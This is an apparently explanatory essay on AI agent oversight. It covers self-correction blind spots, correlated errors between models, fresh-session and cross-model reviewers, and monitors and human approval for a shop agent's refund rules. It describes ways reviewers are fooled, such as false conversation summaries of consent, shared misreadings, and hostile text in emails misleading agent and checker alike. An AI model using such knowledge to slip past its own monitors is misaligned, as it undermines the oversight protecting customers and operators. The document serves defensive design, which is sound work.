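On trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error came from the user, but 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own output. Its blind spot, the relative drop between the two rates, was therefore 57% (1 − 42.7/99.7). The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering. The tests also included school mathematics with errors inserted by GPT-4.1, and harder problems with real errors made by a model.

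Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Models trained for long reasoning had a small blind spot or none. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In the ordinary training sets he examined, the typical example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", whereas examples generated by reasoning models often contain dozens.

To test that explanation, he trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Most of the improvement came from the model correcting more of its own errors. On school mathematics, its accuracy after an error of its own rose from 2% to 36%. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it also shrank to some extent because the model got worse at correcting the user, with accuracy after a user's error falling from 65% to 56%.

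Tsui also compared the internal activations of two small models in the two conditions. When he shifted the activations towards the pattern for a user's error, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 26% of the school mathematics errors in its own output instead of 2%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. The role attached to a text thus influences whether the model corrects it. (In this design the role and the position in the conversation always change together, so Tsui doesn't claim that authorship itself is the cause.)

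The large blind spot Tsui found seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that the bias is often small for text the model didn't write, since the models didn't write the inserted errors either. One difference is that Khullar and colleagues always asked for a rating, while Tsui let the model continue. "Wait" may work because it acts like a request to look again.

Asking a model to check its own reasoning isn't always enough. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, inserted a wrong claim into a model's earlier reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B never identified the wrong arithmetic as an error. When the researchers repeated the claim in a block labelled as memory, the model identified the error in 87% of cases. Moving the claim to an outside source helped significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Warning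 Qwen2.5 72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors reduced the share of errors it identified from 17% to 3%.

Each of these figures comes from about 30 tasks. The figures overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers kept only tasks on which the model had already failed to correct the claim without being asked. The models also often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. That may be good enough in mathematics, where only the final answer counts, but a reviewer that silently works out which order Ana meant doesn't protect her, because the harness blocks a cancellation only if the reviewer objects.

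### Do inserted errors resemble real ones?

Tsui inserts errors because he needs mistakes the model is known to be able to correct. A model that fails to correct its own natural error may lack the knowledge to do so. But an inserted error may be easy for a model to recognize because the model would never have made it.

His own follow-up test supports the objection. He took errors that small models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's errors. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to correct. He doesn't present the 64.5% as an estimate of failures in deployment. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction. If that is right, inserted errors will become less representative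 of real ones as models improve.

The results for GPT-5's patches suggest the opposite. Some of the patches contained real errors, and in the neutral format GPT-5 distinguished the faulty ones from the correct ones almost perfectly. GPT-5 is much stronger than the models in Tsui's follow-up, and it only had to rate faulty patches lower, whereas Tsui's models had to find the right answer. The effect of authorship therefore depends on how many of its own errors the model can recognize at all. If Ana's request is of a kind the model always misreads, a neutral format won't help.

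### When agent and checker read the same false statement

Reviewing an action in a fresh session removes the authorship cue. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) suggests that this is one reason such reviews work better, but doesn't measure it directly. The reviewer still depends on the information the harness gives it. If compaction has deleted a rule, neither the agent nor a reviewer reading the same record will see it. If a tool wrongly reports that an order has no earlier refunds, a second full refund looks acceptable to both. Hostile text in an email or a web page can also mislead both in the same way.

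A better reviewer doesn't solve this problem. Let $q$ be the share of wrong actions that look correct given the information both have, and $m$ the share of the remaining wrong actions that the reviewer misses. Its false negative rate is

$$q + (1-q)\,m.$$

If 30 of 100 wrong cancellations rest on a false statement in the record ($q = 0.3$), and the reviewer misses 10% of the other 70 ($m = 0.1$), it approves 30 + 7 = 37. A perfect reviewer with the same record would still approve the 30. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model, or one from another company, can reduce $m$ but not $q$.

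In a further experiment by Chen, Su and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B adopted a wrong arithmetic claim in about 83% of cases when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but in at most 3.3% when it came from a user, a tool or a memory block. When the prompt instructed the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the rate for memory blocks rose to 70%. A harness that instructs its reviewer to rely on an official summary of the conversation could have a similar effect.

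Arithmetic is also an unusually favourable case, because the model can recalculate the result from the question. A reviewer can't work out whether a customer consented in the same way, so it needs her actual words to check the summary against.

### A mistaken "the customer agreed"

A false record of consent can hide a violation of R4. Suppose the agent lists Ana's three orders by number and asks whether it should cancel them. She replies, "If 4417 is the lamp, yes please." She has agreed to cancel one order, but the agent takes her reply as a yes to all three. After a long discussion about delivery dates, compaction reduces the exchange to "customer agreed to cancel all three orders". The agent then proposes the cancellations.

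If the harness asks the agent in the same conversation whether Ana agreed, the agent will probably confirm the cancellations, because it proposed them itself and its context contains the statement that she agreed.

A reviewer in a fresh session has no proposal of its own to defend. But if it receives only the summary and the three tool calls, it finds that the three cancellations the agent proposes match the three that Ana agreed to, according to the summary. It reasons correctly from this input and still approves the wrong action. A second reviewer with the same input would approve it too, so their agreement would not be evidence of what Ana wanted.

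The reviewer can catch the mistake only if it also receives Ana's reply, which mentions just one order number. Auto mode's classifier would receive the reply but might still treat it as consent to all three cancellations. This kind of error caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

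## What makes a check independent

More reviewers with the same model and the same input don't help Ana, so a useful checker needs something of its own. There are four candidates:

| What the checker has of its own | Example in the shop | Errors it can remove | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A fresh session without the agent's reasoning | Slips, and leniency towards the model's own actions | Misreadings the model repeats every time |
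| Model | A reviewer from another company | Misreadings peculiar to the agent's model | Misreadings that both models share |
| Information | Ana's original messages and the order records | Actions that rest on a false or incomplete summary | Misreadings of correct information |
| Method | Code that adds up the refunds | Errors of judgement about anything code can compute | Mistakes in the rule the code applies |

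Most experiments change two or more of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

### A fresh context

A second copy of the same software can serve as a backup if it runs in slightly different conditions. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes Tandem computers that ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The pair survived 82% of software failures, because many faults cause a failure only in a particular state and the two copies were rarely in the same state. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers slightly changed inputs that had made a program fail, then ran it again. The chance of another failure ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault.

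A fresh session of the same model adds little independence as a check, because it removes an error only if a small change of context is enough to change the model's output.

The measured benefit of a fresh session varies. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed them either in the original session or in a fresh one. The score, F1, combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its reported errors that matched a planted one. Fresh sessions scored 28.6% and original sessions 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The fresh sessions didn't receive the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the context. A second review in the original session scored lower, at 21.7%.

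Khullar and colleagues found much larger effects when models rated whole actions. A reviewer agent's job is more like rating a proposed action than searching a document for planted errors, so a fresh session is still worth using. It requires little beyond the extra model call.

### Separately written programs

Using a different model as the checker assumes that different makers make different mistakes. Software engineers made the same assumption about N-version programming, and Knight and Leveson tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system that decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random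 inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, but at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

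Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes the individual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second explanation would also apply to a model that checks its work while solving a problem. Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one small application. Extra versions can still be useful. Littlewood and colleagues report that a majority vote of three of these programs was on average ten times as reliable as a single program, although some trios were worse than some single programs.

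These experiments matter again because language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) models each development method as having its own difficult inputs, so the covariance term in the earlier formula determines how much using a different method helps. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the worst case is Eckhardt and Lee's, in which the same inputs are difficult for both versions. If the covariance is negative, a pair of versions is more reliable than a pair whose versions fail independently.

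Suppose again that the shop's agent always misreads 2% of situations and misreads the others 0.5% of the time. A reviewer from another company is equally reliable, but a different 2% may be difficult for it. If a reviewer that misreads a situation approves the agent's wrong action, the overlap between the two sets determines almost everything:

| Overlap of the difficult situations | Wrong actions approved per 10,000 situations |
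|---|---|
| Complete | 200 |
| Half | 101 |
| None | 2 |

If failures were independent, the figure would be about 6. The calculation assumes that the two models are equally good. A weak reviewer that does poorly in all the situations that are hard for the agent, and in many others, would approve more wrong actions than the agent's own model would.

### Wrong answers that different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On the Helm leaderboard, which covers 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

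A shared developer explained only a small part of this agreement. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy and other characteristics, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm and 6.6 points more often on HuggingFace. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers know of no public connection between them.

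The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a false negative rate. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and accepts the agent's answer if the two match. If the checker is wrong on 30% of the questions the agent got wrong, and picks the same wrong option on 60% of those, it accepts 18% of the agent's errors. A more accurate checker can therefore accept fewer of the agent's errors even if it picks the same wrong option more often when both are wrong.

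Some of the agreement may not reflect shared misconceptions. If a question's answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and the leaderboard will count that as a shared error. The models are also older than those in current agents.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) includes newer models, though on far fewer questions. The main data come from 53 participants in a graduate course, who had GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions answer difficult science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% of the time when at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, so strong agreement barely indicated whether an answer was right.

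Ding then put 46 of these questions to three Claude models:

| Claude model | Questions that it and GPT-4.1 both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Ding calls the comparison exploratory, and like the leaderboards, it may be flawed because a few of the questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled. All four models got six of the questions wrong. An operator who took agreement between GPT and Claude as confirmation would have accepted some of these wrong answers.

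### Tests of a second model as checker

Shared wrong answers show that a second model isn't independent of the first, but Lu and colleagues compared 37 models and found that a second model is still generally a better checker than the first model checking itself. The verifier gain was largest when the solver and checker came from different families, smaller for two models of the same family and smallest for a model checking itself. Training for reasoning made self-checks less useful but increased the gain from checking other families' answers.

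Family membership is only a rough measure of difference, so Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the text of the solutions was, on average, for each pair of 12 models. The more alike the solver's and checker's solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. An operator could make the same comparison between an agent and several candidate reviewers before choosing one.

When a strong model checks other families, many of the solutions come from weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to catch than its own. This may explain part of the advantage in the results for strong models.

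The checking model's capability matters. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), Jain had models generate eight solutions to each of 86 competition problems and then choose one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one for only 41.9%. Compared with self-selection, selection by a stronger model from another family was 3.5 percentage points more accurate, and selection by a weaker one was 2.3 points less accurate. These differences are only three problems gained and two lost, so the direction is plausible but the sizes are unreliable.

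Song also tested review by a second model on the documents with planted errors. One review by a fresh Claude session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude sessions found 64 (42.7%). GPT-5.4 scored higher on the tutorials and Claude slightly higher on code, although Song didn't test these differences for significance. Both models found only about a fifth of the missing functions, which fits the earlier evidence that omissions are hard to detect.

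This may be because a different model finds different errors, or because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer. On the documents for which all the reviews succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored no higher than Claude did in its own session. Song acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one.

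Other limits make the 56.7% and 42.7% less certain. Song is the only author, and the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw model output. Song excluded one run of reviews in the original session because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The fresh Claude runs varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the published pairing is among the most favourable. The program that matched the reviewers' reports with the planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings in the first run, where 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English.

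The experiment is also limited because Claude planted the errors on instruction, in separate sessions, rather than making them through misunderstanding. It therefore can't show how well GPT-5.4 catches Claude's systematic errors, which is where a second model should help most.

A different model can also reject correct work. In Pandit and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly rejected about 7% of its own correct proof steps but 15% of GPT-5's. In Song's experiment, the outside reviewers sometimes wrongly reported that an unfamiliar tool or feature didn't exist. A team that switches to another company's model as its reviewer should expect to adjust its policy until the false positive rate is acceptable.

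### Information from outside the conversation

None of these reviewers learned anything new about the world, whereas a reviewer that queries the order database does.

For a check to be independent, the reviewer has to obtain the information itself. If the agent looks up an order and passes on its own description, the reviewer is only checking the agent's account. Even a direct query doesn't protect against errors in the database, since the agent and the reviewer would read the same wrong entry.

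*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI let its code reviewer read the whole project and run code. Earlier reviewers mostly saw only the changed lines. With the wider access, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Special training for code review improved it further.

The reviewer is the same underlying model as the coding agent, so its review is a self-check, but it works with its own context and information. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on the model's own code.

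Another of their tests gives some reason for doubt. They measured how many known bugs the reviewer found as they reduced the amount of reasoning it could do. It found fewer bugs in model-written code than in human-written code, and the gap grew as they cut the reasoning. Shared blind spots could cause this, but so could bugs that are harder to find. The known bugs were ones that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test leaves out bugs that both generations of the reviewer miss and probably overstates the share of bugs found.

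OpenAI accepts some missed bugs to keep false alarms rare, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. Its researchers warn against treating a review without comments as proof that code is safe.

### Why the agent's own tests may repeat its misreading

An agent's test of its own code has the same weakness as its test of Ana's cancellations. The computer produces the observed result, but the agent compares it with an expected result that it supplied itself.

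Suppose a developer asks a shop's coding agent for a function that refunds "the delivery charge if the order arrives late". The agent takes "late" to mean after the date the carrier last announced, but the shop means after the date it promised the customer. The agent writes a test in which the carrier moves delivery from Monday to Thursday, the parcel arrives on Wednesday, and the expected refund is $0. The function returns $0 and the test passes, even though the shop owes the customer a refund.

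The agent's own test would catch a slip, such as a comparison with the wrong sign. It would catch the misreading of "late" only if the expected result came from another source. The developer could supply three worked examples, or the harness could run tests that people wrote before the agent started. A fresh session could also write tests from the request without seeing the function. If it reads the request differently, some tests will fail and somebody will look at the request again, but a session of the same model may well misread "late" in the same way.

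Running two versions of a program and comparing their outputs has the same limit. Engineers have proposed this as an easier alternative to working out the correct results, assuming that two programs seldom contain the same fault. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two programs that both failed to account for the 180-degree angle could produce the same wrong output.

### A different method

Engineers who build critical systems often use instruments that differ in how they measure as well as in who made them. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of aircraft with several instruments that use different physical effects to estimate speed or altitude. They also describe separate monitors that keep a system's commands within a safe range without working out which command would be best.

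R2's comparison with the ledger works like such a monitor. For R4, code can do part of the check. A fresh session of the model first lists the items in Ana's message, and it can get that list wrong. The harness can then look up which orders contain those items and compare the order numbers with the proposed cancellations.

### Checks for the four rules

The shop can now choose a check for each rule:

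| Rule | Main check | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| R1: no order details before identification | A monitor compares the identified customer with the order's owner | An impostor who knows the customer's details, or order details that reach a message without a lookup |
| R2: refunds never exceed payments | The payment tool checks the ledger and pays in one operation | Refunds or errors that the ledger doesn't show |
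| R3: refunds only to the original method or an existing gift card | A monitor reads the order and the customer's profile | A gift card that a thief has added to the profile |
| R4: only what the customer asked | A separate reviewer reads the customer's messages and queries the orders | Misreadings it shares with the agent, and ambiguous consent |
| Irreversible actions under any rule | A person approves the action | Requests the person approves out of habit |

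R1 to R3 don't need a model's judgement, so a reviewer agent shouldn't be their main protection. For R4, the reviewer should run in a fresh session that presents the proposal neutrally. It should preferably use a different model that is at least as capable as the agent's. It needs Ana's own words instead of a summary. Its policy should require the agent to ask her when a request is unclear, because she has information that no model has.

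After Ana's reply about order 4417, the monitors let all three proposed cancellations through because the cancellations break only R4. The reviewer queries the database, finds the lamp in order 4417 and blocks the other two cancellations. If the reviewer also misreads her reply, the orders are lost unless the shop can reinstate them. A one-hour delay before cancellations take effect would give Ana time to see the confirmation email and object.

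A refund to a gift card arrives immediately, so any delay has to come before the payment. A clerk should approve large refunds first, and needs to see the same evidence as the reviewer. If the approval screen shows only "customer agreed", the clerk can't check whether that is true, just like a reviewer given a false summary. The shop should also keep approval requests rare, since people who approve many of them stop reading.

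Even when reviewers err independently, adding one blocks more acceptable actions. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of violations and block 5% of acceptable actions, and either can block an action. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 4% of violations but block 9.75% of acceptable actions. If they err on exactly the same cases, the second reviewer changes neither figure. An operator can measure how much their errors overlap by running both on the same sample of the agent's own actions, including wrong ones that a person has labelled.

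### Who checks the specification

Every check depends on a statement of what it should enforce, such as a formula for R3 or the reviewer's written policy. Knight and Leveson's 27 students all worked from one specification, so an error in it could have misled all of them. The researchers reduced this risk by using a specification that had been tested and corrected in an earlier experiment.

Writing a rule more than once helps only if the authors are independent. Knight and Leveson mention an experiment in which one person wrote specifications in three languages, and call the specifications' independence "syntactic only". They also describe an experiment with two independently written formal specifications, which the engineers compared mathematically before anyone wrote the programs.

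The shop could do the same with R3. A manager and a model each write a version from the policy, and a solver such as Z3 searches for a refund that one version allows and the other blocks. If one version accepts any identifier containing "gift_card" and the other accepts only cards in the customer's profile, the solver will find a refund to a card that doesn't exist. The manager then decides which version is right. If the manager and the model misunderstood the policy in the same way, the solver won't find the error.

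Models can write specifications that a formal tool accepts. In a pilot for *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), the program verifier VeriFast accepted more than 60% of the results from each of the three best models, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o. Acceptance means the code provably meets the specification, but it doesn't rule out a specification gap.

Keeping people apart to make their work independent can leave errors in a specification. Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 airliner because this would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Littlewood and colleagues explain that Boeing considered such communication an important defence against errors in the requirements. The person who writes the shop's monitor should therefore talk to the clerks who handle refunds, even though the monitor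 itself must not rely on the agent's reports.

R4 has no formula to inspect, so the manager has to check the reviewer's policy on examples. She could take 100 past conversations, decide what each customer asked for before seeing the agent's action, and compare her decisions with the reviewer's. In unclear cases, a second person should decide separately. If they disagree about what a customer wanted, the policy should require the agent to ask.
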